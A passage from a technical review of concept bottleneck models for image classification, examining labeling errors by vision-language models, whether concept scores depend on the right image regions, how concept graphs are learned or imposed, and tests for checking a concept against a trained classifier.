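Over thousands of images, errors unrelated to the images' content tend to cancel in this way. Random flips don't cancel completely, though. If a quarter of the labels flip, images with a boat have an average label of 0.75 instead of 1, and images without one have an average of 0.25 instead of 0. The fitted scores move toward 0.5 but mostly stay on the correct side of it, which explains why the noisy labels did so little damage.

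The mistakes of vision-language models are more like the third row. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured how labeling errors by CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlate with activations. On Elements and on 50 attributes of real birds, all three models' errors correlated significantly with the activations, while randomly flipped labels did not.

They also suggest using the average correlation to choose among imperfect labelers, but their own results are evidence against this. On Elements, Grounding DINO had the lowest average (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which would make it the best choice, yet its labels gave by far the worst result under the correct rule. The size of the errors matters as well as their correlation, and an average over all concepts can be low even when the labeler misses a few of them entirely.

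We can't assume that the percentages from Elements apply to photographs. Grounding DINO learned from natural images, so colored shapes on a white background are unusually hard for it. Each class in Elements is also defined entirely by a combination of concepts, so a correct rule exists, whereas no list of attributes defines a zebra that exactly. The bird results confirm that systematic labeling errors occur in real photographs, but they don't show how much damage those errors do.

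### Vision-language models as annotators

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* compares labels from vision-language models with existing annotations on three datasets. It uses each dataset's own list of concepts, so badly chosen concepts can't explain the disagreement. The table gives, in percent, average precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels that the model finds).

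| Annotator | Rendered 3D scenes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 / 30 | 58 / 65 | 53 / 58 |
| Grounding DINO | 18 / 64 | 56 / 54 | 97 / 90 |
| LLaVA | 13 / 13 | 69 / 67 | 92 / 66 |

The worst results are for the rendered scenes, where the concepts are simple colors, shapes and positions. The paper suggests that the unfamiliar style of the images is the cause, since the training data for all three models must have included ordinary colors. Grounding DINO's strong result on birds may be partly due to the shortcut in VLG-CBM's labeling. The standard bird labels apply to whole species, so the concept lists alone would supply much of the answer.

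Bottlenecks trained on such labels could still predict classes well. The next table compares the label-free pipeline, which gets its labels from CLIP, with a bottleneck trained on the datasets' own concept labels. All values run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Images | Training labels | Class predictions (F1) | Concept scores (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rendered scenes | dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 |
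| rendered scenes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| birds | dataset | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |

AUC measures how reliably images with a concept receive higher scores than images without it. Random scores should give about 0.5. Whole models fall strangely far below that, so the gap between the rows is safer to rely on than the exact values. On birds, replacing the dataset's labels with CLIP's lowered class accuracy by one point and removed most of the quality of the concept scores.

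All three annotators are old or small by the standards of late 2026. A larger multimodal model might label better, but the paper notes that people who build bottleneck models rarely use one because of the cost. Building a label-free model for ImageNet would require checking more than a million images for thousands of concepts.

Some evaluations can't detect these errors because they use the vision-language model's scores as the truth. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet propose concepts for sorting illustrated news articles into categories. For each article and concept, they added CLIP's similarity score for the picture to a text model's score for the abstract, and treated the sum as the concept's true value. They measured concept detection by how far the bottleneck's values were from these sums. A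 bottleneck that copied CLIP's confusion of boats with water would therefore count as accurate.

### The right answer from the wrong part of the image

Even correct labels don't guarantee that a score depends on the property it names. A label marks a cat's leg as visible but doesn't give its location. If legs usually appear with another part or a certain background, a model can learn to recognize those instead and still score "leg" correctly.

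In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) give two such examples from a concept embedding model. The model correctly detected the inner side of a lampshade, but the strongest evidence for that score was on the lamp's stem. It also correctly detected a cat's leg, but the strongest evidence was in the background. They located the evidence with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image raises a score and shows the result as a heat map.

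Their own system, EA-CBM, learns from regions that people have marked in the training images. It divides each image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, computes a local score for the concept at every patch, and averages the 256 local scores to get the concept score. Training adds three requirements to the usual ones:

- The features inside the marked region should match the weights for that concept better than the weights for any other.
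- The local scores should be positive inside the region and negative outside it.
- Erasing the region should lower the concept score more than erasing a control region in the same image.

The control region is needed because erasing any patch makes an image look odd, which alone may change the score. As the control, Yan and colleagues use either another part of similar size or the target's outline moved elsewhere on the object.

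In this comparison, a system scores a hit when a square window around the strongest point of its heat map touches the marked region. The table shows the percentage of hits, averaged over concepts, for EA-CBM and the best of twelve other bottlenecks on each dataset.

| Images | Best other bottleneck | EA-CBM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 56.0 | 83.2 | 27.2 |
| objects and animals (Pascal-Part) | 59.5 | 89.7 | 30.2 |
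| building facades (MonuMAI) | 64.5 | 91.0 | 26.5 |
| computer-drawn birds (FunnyBirds) | 88.2 | 99.4 | 11.2 |
| bird photographs (CUB) | 56.2 | 98.4 | 42.2 |
| celebrity faces (CelebA) | 91.3 | 99.9 | 8.6 |

The test is lenient because the window covers 16 percent of the image (90 by 90 pixels out of 224 by 224), so a near miss often counts as a hit. Even so, the label-free pipeline scored only 34.3 percent on bird photographs, and VLG-CBM scored 22.4 percent. Small parts were hardest. For regions that cover less than 1 percent of the image, EA-CBM's hit rate was 83.8 percent, while three strong competitors had rates between 38.8 and 52.1 percent.

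EA-CBM also has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on marked regions, unlike nearly all its competitors. A fairer comparison is between versions of EA-CBM with different training requirements. In a second test of these versions, Yan and colleagues filled the marked region with the average color of the rest of the image and checked whether the concept score fell more than when they filled the control regions. If the marked region had no special role, this would happen about half the time. The table shows the results of both tests on bird photographs, in percent.

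| Region requirements used in training | Heat map peaks in or near the region | Erasing the region matters more than the control |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| matching features and local scores | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| erasure only | 23.5 | 95.2 |
| all three | 98.4 | 96.1 |

When trained to peak in the right place, the heat map did so almost every time, but the score depended on that place hardly more than before. Training on erasure had the opposite effect. The heat map can peak in the right place without the score depending much on that place because the backbone's features at one patch can contain information from the whole image. For example, the patch at the beak may have a high local score for "curved beak" because of the bird's overall shape.

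A heat map on the beak is therefore weak evidence that the score depends on the beak, and erasing the beak is a more direct test. The erasure results also need some caution, because those versions of EA-CBM were trained on images with missing regions, though with a different fill from the one used in the test. The concept embedding model had no such training, and on everyday objects, erasing the right region lowered its score more than the control did in only 51.3 percent of cases, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

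Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed any of this. On bird photographs, adding all three requirements lowered class accuracy from 86.2 to 85.9 percent and the standard measure of concept prediction from 32.8 to 32.0.

### When people supply the concept labels

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami and colleagues tested six bottlenecks from several research groups. The models were trained on the datasets' own concept labels, so neither a language model's choice of concepts nor CLIP's errors can explain the results. On birds, five of the six had concept accuracy of 95 or 96 percent, and the other had 72 percent.

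They measured the share of a heat map's positive evidence that falls inside the marked region. Each cell gives the range of this share across the six models, in percent, for one way of computing the heat map.

| Heat-map method | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26–40 | 11–17 | 6–7 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 53–68 | 20–23 | 8–10 |
| Input × Gradient | 22–29 | 11–12 | 5–6 |

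These figures depend partly on the size of the parts. If the evidence were spread evenly over an image, a part covering 5 percent of the image would receive only 5 percent of the evidence. The figures also depend on the method. On birds, Grad-CAM and Input × Gradient ranked the six models in unrelated orders (rank correlation −0.03), so the results can't establish which model is best. But on the two datasets of object parts, no model's evidence was concentrated on the part that the concept names, whichever method produced the heat map.

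PartImageNet also allows a comparison like the one with drawn shapes. It has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts, and many classes share the same parts. A classifier that receives the true yes-or-no value of every concept is only about 12 percent accurate. The three bottlenecks that pass continuous scores to their decision layers reached 71 to 75 percent, while the three that pass yes-or-no values reached 9 or 10 percent.

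All six had concept accuracy of 98 or 99 percent, so their scores look nearly perfect by the usual measure. Most of the continuous models' accuracy must therefore come from leakage, which is information in the scores other than whether the named parts are present.

### Changing one attribute

A more direct test of what a score measures is to change one attribute and keep the rest of the picture the same. Bader and colleagues created the SUB test set to do this. Each image shows a bird with one attribute replaced by another, such as a red crown in place of a black one. A model that responds to the crown should now detect red and no longer detect black.

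Alshami and colleagues ran SUB on their six models, all trained on ordinary bird photographs. The models detected the new attribute in 28 to 34 percent of images and correctly reported that the old one was absent in 50 to 61 percent.

These two figures have to be read together, because a model that answers "present" more often does better on the new attribute and worse on the old one. A model that ignores the image and answers "present" at random with a fixed probability *q* scores *q* on the new attribute and 1 − *q* on the old one, so it averages 50 percent whatever *q* is. The six models did worse than this, averaging between 41 and 46 percent.

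To do worse than that, the models must have responded to something that points to the wrong answer, most likely the rest of the bird. If everything except the crown looks like a species with a black crown, a score that depends on the species will still indicate a black crown. Alshami and colleagues also conclude that the models tend to memorize the set of concepts that goes with each class. Training labels that are the same for every bird of a species encourage this, because a score based on the species fits them as well as a score based on the crown.

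Edited images may also contain flaws or look unlike the models' training photographs, which could lower the scores on both attributes. But random confusion would push the average toward 50 percent, not below it.

SUB can detect errors that tests using marked regions miss. Suppose a score called "curved beak" actually responds to the beak's color. Its heat map peaks on the beak, and erasing the beak lowers the score, so the score passes both of Yan and colleagues' tests. Only a picture with a differently shaped beak of the same color would reveal the error.

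### The cost of knowing the right region

Marking regions takes more work than listing concepts, since someone has to outline or box every part in each image, but Yan and colleagues show that marking a small share of the images can be enough. EA-CBM beat the best other bottleneck on all six datasets, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, with concept labels and marked regions for only 5 percent of the training images. That was 53 images of building facades or 200 of birds, although all 3,994 bird photographs still needed class labels.

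Marking regions in medical images takes an expert, so in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to do without marked regions entirely. They build the bottleneck on the internal code of an image generator. To locate a concept, they change the code step by step along that concept's direction, redraw the image each time, and select the pixels that change consistently. On skin lesions, their concept predictions were as good as those of a system trained with marked regions (both had an average F1 of 63 percent).

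Fang and colleagues offer example images as evidence that the locations are accurate, but they report no localization score, although their skin-lesion dataset includes marked regions they could have used to compute one. Their method can show a doctor which pixels change with a concept, but the doctor has to know whether those are the right pixels.

Every test based on regions depends on knowing where a concept appears in the image, and some concepts have no region to mark. Yan and colleagues had to leave out a bird's size and overall shape, and whether a face is young or blurry. A language model's list for "zebra" might include "a savanna", which fills the whole background, or "no saddle", which describes an absence and so has no location.

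Concepts written by language models rarely come with marked regions, even when they name visible parts. Yan and colleagues also used two datasets, one of flowers and one of food, with concept lists of more than a thousand phrases each that were released with Partially Shared CBMs. Neither dataset has marked regions, so they could not compute a localization score and could only check whether a concept score agreed with the list for the image's class. EA-CBM reached 99.5 percent on flowers by that measure, but concept scores that reflected only the kind of flower would do just as well.

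## Do the links in the graph match how the model combines concepts?

A concept graph also shows how concepts fit together, and this can be wrong even when every score measures the concept it is named after. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024) is one of the most direct attempts to fit a concept structure written by a language model to an already trained classifier. Its method, LVX, builds a tree of visual attributes for each class and leaves the classifier unchanged.

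### Fitting a tree to a trained classifier

LVX first prompts a language model such as ChatGPT with "This is a zebra because" and a worked example. The reply is a nested list under four headings: concepts, substances, attributes and environments. LVX turns this nested list into a tree, so "tail" might have "furry" below it.

An ordinary image classifier can't take text as input, so LVX represents each entry, or node, with pictures. It sends the node's description to Bing's image search or to the image generator Stable Diffusion, discards pictures that CLIP scores as a poor match, and runs the rest through the classifier's backbone. Each node typically has 5 to 30 pictures, and their activations form a set *P*.

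LVX then adapts the trees to the backbone. For each training image, it computes the activations *q* and finds the nearest node in the tree for that image's class. The distance to a node depends only on the node's closest picture *p*:

*D*(*q*, *P*) = the lowest value of −log(1 + 1/‖*q* − *p*‖²) among all *p* in *P*

This equals −0.22 when the two sets of activations are 2 apart, −0.69 when they are 1 apart and −1.61 when they are 0.5 apart, so a lower value means a closer match.

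LVX deletes the nodes that match the fewest training images, along with everything below them, and prompts the language model to add detail to the nodes that match the most. If two classes share a node, such as "ear", LVX prompts the language model to describe how their ears differ. It then gives the new nodes their own pictures, and runs the cycle five times. To explain a prediction, LVX takes the tree of the predicted class, finds the nodes nearest to the image's activations, and shows them with their paths back to the class name.

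### What refinement changed

Yang and Wang compared the refined trees with the language model's original ones on two measures. The first is overlap with human-annotated trees, which is the number of nodes in the largest part that two trees share, divided by the square root of the product of their sizes and multiplied by 100. For example, if a 4-node tree and a 9-node annotated tree have a largest shared part of 3 nodes, their overlap is 100 × 3/√36 = 50. The second measure is the average of *D* over test images and tree nodes. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

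| Explanation | Overlap (higher is better) | Average *D* (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| five random nodes from the class's tree | 28.96 | not reported |
| nearest nodes, original tree | 28.09 | −0.82 |
| nearest nodes, refined tree | 31.09 | −1.33 |

If all nodes were equally far from the images, the change in *D* would mean this distance fell from 0.89 to 0.60. The gain in overlap is modest, since the nearest nodes did no better than random ones before refinement and were about two points ahead afterward. On ImageNet, LVX beat random nodes by 0.8 to 2.0 points across eight networks.

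Overlap also measures plausibility more than faithfulness. ChatGPT wrote the first version of each annotated tree, CLIP then suggested which attributes an image showed, and people checked, corrected and extended the result. The annotations therefore record what people and CLIP find in an image, which may differ from what a ResNet uses. Yang and Wang classify overlap as a measure of plausibility, but they also cite its increase as evidence that the trees match the classifier's internal representation. Their user study has the same limit. The 37 participants chose LVX's explanation over three alternatives 58 percent of the time, but they had no way to know what the classifier had used.

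Overlap also rises with accuracy. On ImageNet, it was 15.9 for the smallest vision transformer and 29.3 for the largest. Yang and Wang interpret this as better models leading to better explanations, but the overlap of random nodes rose almost as much, from 15.1 to 27.3. The likely reason is that LVX uses the wrong tree when the classifier predicts the wrong class.

### Nearness and use

The claim that LVX is faithful is based on the average of *D*. LVX did far better on it than the two baselines, which scored −0.43 and −0.24 with the same network and dataset. But Yang and Wang state that refinement explicitly minimizes this quantity. Deleting distant nodes improves the average no matter how the classifier makes its decisions, so the score isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

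A deeper problem is that refinement doesn't use the decision layer, only the backbone's activations and the true labels of the training images. The decision layer is used only at the end, when its prediction determines which tree LVX searches. If two classifiers share a backbone but give stripes and grass different weights, LVX builds the same trees for both and gives the same explanation for every image they classify the same way.

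Nearness can even favor the wrong features. Take the invented backbone with activations for stripes, grass and mane, and a photograph of a zebra that shows all three, so its activations are (1, 1, 1). Suppose LVX has found one picture for each node:

| Node | Picture | Activations | *D* to the photograph | Weight for zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | striped fabric | (1, 0, 0) | −0.41 | 1 |
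| grassland | an empty meadow | (0, 1, 0) | −0.41 | 2 |
| upright mane | a zebra's head and neck | (1, 0, 1) | −0.69 | 0 |

The photograph goes to "upright mane", the only feature that the decision layer does not use. If all the training photographs are like this one, none will go to "grassland" and LVX may delete it. The average of *D* then improves from −0.50 to −0.55, although grass supplied two thirds of the zebra score.

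The mane ranks higher because its picture also shows stripes. Yang and Wang recognize this problem, noting that a picture for "a dog with a long tail" may also include the head and legs. They also acknowledge that pictures from a search engine or generator can differ from the classifier's own data. They respond that they don't train the classifier on these pictures, but *D* still depends on them. In an experiment with chest x-rays, they took the pictures from the training data instead. A medical version of CLIP both selected those pictures and supplied the explanations treated as correct, so a high score may only show that the method's explanations match that model's.

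The links are untested. A node's parents appear in the explanation because they are on its path, even if the image is far from them. Yang and Wang define the decision layer as linear, so it adds up all the activations in one step. They say the tree reveals the sequence of attributes that influenced the prediction, but that sequence comes from the language model's nested list.

In one of their examples, the classifier mistook a white shark for a killer whale. The explanation included "fins", which both animals have, and "wide tail flukes", which they interpret as a sign of what went wrong in the classifier. But LVX had searched only the killer whale's tree, so it would have returned killer whale attributes whether or not the classifier had responded to anything like flukes.

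LVX shows which of a language model's descriptions, once turned into pictures, are close to a class's images in a particular backbone. People can use this to discard descriptions that match nothing in the data and to find differences between backbones. In one comparison, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T was better at attributes and substances, while the transformer DeiT-B was better at environments.

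Yang and Wang also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to group images according to their paths in the trees, which raised its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 24.1 to 31.4 percent. The fine-tuned classifier had learned to fit the trees, so its improvement isn't evidence about how the original classifier worked.

### Explanations that must follow a hierarchy

Some methods require the explanation to respect a hierarchy. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use CLIP's vectors and a hierarchy from WordNet, a database of word meanings, or from an automatic method. Their system, HCEP, represents each step down the hierarchy as the difference between a concept and its parent:

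cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

Given an image, HCEP looks for a single path from the top whose steps add up to roughly the image's vector. Methods without this requirement can choose any combination of concepts that fits, so they may find "vehicle" in a picture of a cat.

The equation holds for any vectors at all, because the middle terms cancel. It would be just as true that cat = vehicle + (cat − vehicle). Nguyen and colleagues therefore also set out conditions that can fail, such as the step from parent to child being at right angles to the parent:

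(child − parent) · parent = 0

They report that tests on vision-language models support their conditions. This tells us about how CLIP arranges concepts in its space, but it doesn't mean that a classifier first recognizes an animal, then a mammal and then a cat.

Nguyen and colleagues use "more faithful" mainly to mean that HCEP recovers the right concepts more often and keeps them consistent with the hierarchy. HCEP classifies from the concepts it recovers, so the path affects its predictions. But the path could be wrong as an explanation of another classifier. If that classifier responded to a car parked behind the cat, a faithful explanation would include "vehicle", but the hierarchy would rule it out.

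### Three meanings of a link

A tree mostly links things to their parts and kinds. Other graphs link concepts that are supposed to affect one another, and such a link can describe the world, the data or the model's computation. For grass and stripes, the three claims are:

| What the link describes | Claim about grass and stripes | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| the world | zebras live on grassland | ask a zoologist |
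| the data | photographs with stripes usually show grass | count labels in the training set |
| the model's computation | grass changes the stripes score, or changes how much stripes add to the zebra score | change the grass and watch the scores |

The first two claims can be true while the third is false, as with the invented classifier that simply adds stripes and grass. A language model is best suited to proposing links of the first kind. The filter Yu and Zhao applied to their text graphs, described in the first section, keeps links between statistically dependent concepts, so it checks the second kind.

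### Links learned with the classifier

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, let training find the links. Their Graph CBM has a table *A* with a weight for every pair of concepts. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the classifier. Before the decision step, the model mixes each concept score with the scores of linked concepts:

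new scores = *σ*(*N* × old scores)

Here *N* is the table *A* after adding a link from each concept to itself and then rescaling to account for how many links each concept has. The symbol *σ* is a simple nonlinear function. The model does this three times, with a separate table each time.

Suppose "fur" scores 1.0, "whiskers" scores 0.2, and a link of weight 1 joins them. If *σ* leaves positive numbers unchanged, each new score is the average of the two old ones, so both become 0.6. If someone corrects the fur score to 0, both become 0.1. The decision step receives only these mixed scores, so the link is part of the model's computation.

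The drawback is that the "whiskers" score now partly measures fur. When Xu, Weng and colleagues added the graph to a bottleneck trained on human concept labels for birds, class accuracy rose from 78.5 to 80.0 percent, but the quality of the concept scores (AUC) fell from 70.4 to 68.3 percent.

In bottlenecks without human labels, the graph raised accuracy on all five datasets in the main comparison. The gain ranged from 0.1 points for the label-free pipeline on CIFAR-10 to 10.2 points for another bottleneck on the flowers dataset.

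Xu, Weng and colleagues also had ChatGPT name 50 pairs of closely related bird concepts and used these as links in place of the learned ones. Accuracy was 77.7 percent with ChatGPT's links and 77.1 percent with the learned ones, compared with 74.7 percent for the same type of bottleneck without a graph. They conclude that a learned graph can match a "ground-truth" one.

The result may also mean that accuracy can't show which links are right, since two graphs from different sources work about equally well. There was no control graph with 50 random pairs. In earlier experiments, random words often gave the same accuracy as real concepts, so random links might also match the accuracy of the links in these graphs.

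One learned link joins "a loud, harsh cry" to "a raucous call". Xu, Weng and colleagues present it as a correlation that a language model would miss, but a photograph can't show either sound. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so CLIP probably gives them similar scores for any picture. If so, the link reflects CLIP's text encoder more than it reflects birds.

They also removed links one at a time from the version trained on human labels, leaving a link out if accuracy didn't fall. This cut the number of links by nearly two thirds, from 679 to 239, while accuracy went from 80.0 to 80.4 percent. The removed links may still have affected the classifier's scores, since a link can change many scores without changing which class scores highest. Removing a link may also fail to lower accuracy only because another link does the same job.

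In another experiment, Xu, Weng and colleagues masked or altered some of the concepts. Accuracy fell less when the damaged concepts had links than when they were isolated. The researchers attribute this to neighbors restoring the lost information, but redundancy could also explain it. If linked concepts are often near-synonyms, like the two bird calls, losing one would lower accuracy only slightly even without a graph.

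### Links drawn by a designer

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a designer's graph. In the concept and decision layers, their system, CREAM, deletes every connection the graph doesn't allow. If the graph has no path from "shoes" to "T-shirt", changing the shoes score can't affect the T-shirt score.

This guarantees only that links missing from the graph are also missing from the model. Training can still give an allowed connection a weight close to zero, so a link in the graph may have little or no effect.

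The clearest test uses Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small gray pictures of clothing in ten classes. In the graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", which leads to T-shirt, pullover and shirt. "Shoes" leads to sandal, sneaker and ankle boot. The eight concepts can't separate the classes within either group of three. A classifier that knows every concept perfectly gets the other four classes right and has to guess within the groups, so its best possible accuracy is

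(4 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 60 percent

Anything above 60 percent must come from leakage, unless the classifier has another source of information.

| Bottleneck | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ordinary, with every concept linked to every class | 91.2 |
| CREAM, restricting only the links between concepts | 67.6 |
| CREAM, restricting only the links from concepts to classes | 57.3 |
| CREAM, restricting both | 57.1 |
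| CREAM, restricting both but with a path around the concepts | 92.4 |

Restricting the links to the classes removed all the leakage this test can detect, which is good evidence that an imposed graph can constrain a classifier. But the test only works when the true concepts leave the class uncertain. On the bird data, the true concepts determine the class completely, so the ceiling is 100 percent and the measured leakage is zero whatever the model does.

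The model in the last row of the table adds a side channel, which passes information from the backbone to the decision layer, bypassing the concepts. The side channel raises accuracy by 35 points. Kalampalikis and colleagues switch it off at random during training so that the classifier keeps using the concepts, and they estimate that the concepts still supply about 80 percent of the classifier's predictive power. But the graph shows nothing about how this classifier distinguishes a shirt from a T-shirt.

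Kalampalikis and colleagues also tested links between concepts, such as the one from "clothes" to "tops". When they changed the parent concepts and let the changes spread through the graph, accuracy stayed almost the same. It improved only when they changed the concepts linked directly to classes.

One possible reason is the way CREAM spreads a change from one concept to another. The link from "clothes" to "tops" lets "tops" use the backbone information assigned to "clothes" as well as its own, but it doesn't pass on the clothes score. To spread a change in that score, CREAM has to work backward to the inputs that would have produced the new score, and this step can give impossible values. Kalampalikis and colleagues also suggest that the classifier barely uses these links, even though they are in both the graph and the model's architecture, because each concept's own inputs are enough. An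 earlier model that they gave the same graph behaved in the same way, which somewhat favors this second explanation.

Different graphs also gave similar accuracy. CREAM detected smiles in photographs of faces with 80.9 percent accuracy using a designer's graph and 79.6 percent using one that an algorithm extracted from data. An ordinary bottleneck with a side channel also reached 79.6 percent. The spread between runs with the extracted graph was 2.2 points, larger than any of these differences.

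The smile graph has an arrow from "high cheekbones" to "smiling", although smiling lifts the cheeks. Like the arrow from swelling to arthritis, it describes what the classifier infers, and Kalampalikis and colleagues say they make no causal assumptions. They mention language models only as a possible future source of links. A language model asked how smiling and cheekbones are related could reasonably draw the arrow in either direction.

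### Links between signs of disease

In *Vision-Language Models Guided Graph Concept Reasoning for Interpretable Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis*, Xu, Luo and colleagues take links from a language model in one version of their system, VLM-GCR. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to blood vessels in the retina, and doctors divide it into five grades. VLM-GCR uses six kinds of lesion as concepts, including hemorrhages and microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels.

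If the training images have lesion labels, the number on the link between two lesions is the share of images of a given grade that show both. Without labels, the number is GPT-4.1's estimate of this share among patients in general, based on its background knowledge.

VLM-GCR first makes a preliminary guess at the grade and uses it to weight the links. Suppose hemorrhages and microaneurysms appear together in 10 percent of mild cases and 80 percent of moderate ones. If the preliminary guess is 30 percent mild and 70 percent moderate, the link starts at

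0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59

The system then passes information between linked lesions three times before predicting the final grade. The classifier can depart from the links, because they are only starting weights and the network also learns how much of the incoming information to keep.

This design complicates the explanation because the preliminary grade also affects the lesion scores through the links. A doctor would expect the system to find lesions and infer the grade from them. A high score for hemorrhages may partly reflect an early guess that the disease is moderate, which would make the score weaker evidence for that grade than it appears.

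Xu, Luo and colleagues measured what the graph contributes when the links come from labels. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Graph | Grades | Lesions |
|---|---|---|
| separate links for each grade | 94.7 | 93.5 |
| the same links for every grade | 94.1 | 92.5 |
| none | 93.6 | 92.2 |

The graph helps slightly, and more so when the links depend on the grade. There is no such comparison for GPT-4.1's links, so the results can't show whether those links help. Xu, Luo and colleagues also describe how a doctor could edit a link to correct a diagnosis. They report scores for correcting lesions and grades, but for correcting links they give only an illustration.

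### How to test a single link

The next table compares the five systems.

| System | Source of the links | Does the classifier have to follow them? | What the experiments compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVX | a language model, then pruning by distance | no, it is already trained | refined trees, original trees and random nodes |
| HCEP | WordNet or an automatic method | yes | methods with and without a hierarchy |
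| Graph CBM | training | yes, its scores pass through them | learned links, ChatGPT's links and no links |
| CREAM | a designer | it can't add links, but it can ignore them | a designer's links, links extracted from data and no links |
| VLM-GCR | label counts or GPT-4.1 | no, they are starting weights | counted links and no links |

None of these works compares a language model's links with the links that a frozen classifier uses. LVX comes close because it doesn't change the classifier, but it measures only nearness. Graph CBM used its ChatGPT links in a new classifier, which could adapt to them during training.

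An intervention could make the comparison. Take the earlier example of a link under which stripes count only when there is grass. Testing it takes four versions of the same photograph, with both features, with only one of them, and with neither. Let *s*(1, 0) be the zebra score with stripes but no grass, and so on. The interaction between the two concepts is

*I* = *s*(1, 1) − *s*(1, 0) − *s*(0, 1) + *s*(0, 0)

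This is the amount by which grass changes the effect of stripes. Two invented classifiers give different results:

| Rule for the zebra score | Both | Stripes only | Grass only | Neither | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × stripes + 2 × grass | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 × stripes × grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The proposed link is wrong for the first classifier and right for the second. We can distinguish the classifiers only with the two photographs that show a single feature.

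The test has to use class scores, not probabilities, because converting scores to probabilities distorts *I*. If the only other class is "horse", with a score of 0, the first classifier's zebra probabilities are 0.95, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.50. These give *I* = −0.16, although the classifier simply adds the two concepts.

The changes also have to be made to the image, because adding fixed amounts to the activations just before a linear decision layer always gives *I* = 0. Any interaction must arise earlier, in the backbone. For example, grass might make the backbone encode stripes more strongly. Measuring the stripes score with and without grass in the image would reveal this, and would also test the simpler claim that one concept affects another's score.

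A single pair of concepts is weak evidence, so the test needs many photographs and many pairs. Half the pairs would be ones the language model linked, and the other half would be ones it left unlinked but that appear together about as often in the training images. Without this matching, a difference between the two halves might only reflect correlations in the data. If interactions are no larger for the linked pairs than for the unlinked ones, the test gives no evidence that the links describe the classifier, though they may still be true of the world.

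The test is easier for a model such as Graph CBM. Researchers can set one link's weight to zero, leave everything else alone, and record how much each class score changes on each image. This would detect links that affect the scores without affecting accuracy.

The four-photograph test doesn't work for some links. A picture can't show a furry tail without showing a tail, so for a link between "tail" and "furry tail", one of the four photographs can't exist. Many of the links in LVX's trees are like this, as are the links from animal to mammal to cat in HCEP. They follow from what the words mean, so they would be true whichever classifier the graph was supposed to explain.

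## How can a proposed concept be tested against a classifier that is already trained?

Testing a link requires edited photographs for every combination of two concepts. To test a single concept, researchers can often work with the classifier's activations instead. The four main tests support increasingly strong claims. In the formulas below, *z* is the vector of activations for an image, and *s*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b* is the decision layer's score for one class.

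### Is the concept decodable?

The weakest test is a linear probe. Someone collects photographs with and without the concept and fits a weighted sum of activations that should equal 1 for the first group and 0 for the second:

*p*(*z*) = *v* · *z* + *a*

A probe that works on new photographs shows only that the concept can be decoded from the activations. If the probe fails, the activations may still encode the concept in a form that no weighted sum can recover. The weights *v* also give a direction in which the activations move as the concept becomes stronger.

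### Is the class score sensitive to it?

The directional derivative measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move along *v*, which is first scaled to length 1:

∇*s*(*z*) · *v* = limit of (*s*(*z* + *δv*) − *s*(*z*)) / *δ* as *δ* approaches 0

*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV finds *v* by training a linear classifier to separate pictures of the concept from other pictures.

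With a linear decision layer, the derivative is *w* · *v* for every image, including images that don't show the concept. A positive value therefore means that more of the concept would raise the score, but not that the concept contributed to a given prediction.

The direction may also mix two concepts. In the invented classifier that gives stripes a weight of 1 and manes a weight of 0, a "mane" direction learned from striped animals has a derivative of 0.71 instead of 0.

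### Does erasing the concept change the output?

The simplest erasure subtracts the part of the activations that lies along *v*:

*r* = *z* − (*v* · *z*) *v*

Putting *r* into the decision layer gives

*s*(*r*) = *s*(*z*) − (*v* · *z*)(*w* · *v*)

The loss is the amount of the concept in this image times the directional derivative, so the result of erasure depends on what the image shows. The weakness of erasure is that directions for different concepts often overlap. Suppose a class has weights (1, 1), the direction for "stripes" is (1, 0), and the direction for "short fur" is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows two ways to erase stripes from an image with activations (2, 1).

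| Erasure | Activations | Stripes | Short fur | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| subtract the stripes direction | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| remove stripes but preserve fur | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |

Stripes appear to be worth 2 points with the first method and 0.5 with the second. The first method also removes more than half of the fur. The second method needs a larger change and raises an activation to 2.5, which may be more than any real photograph produces.

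Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, derived a general formula for the second method:

*r* = *z* − *C G*⁺(*C*ᵀ*z* − *t*)

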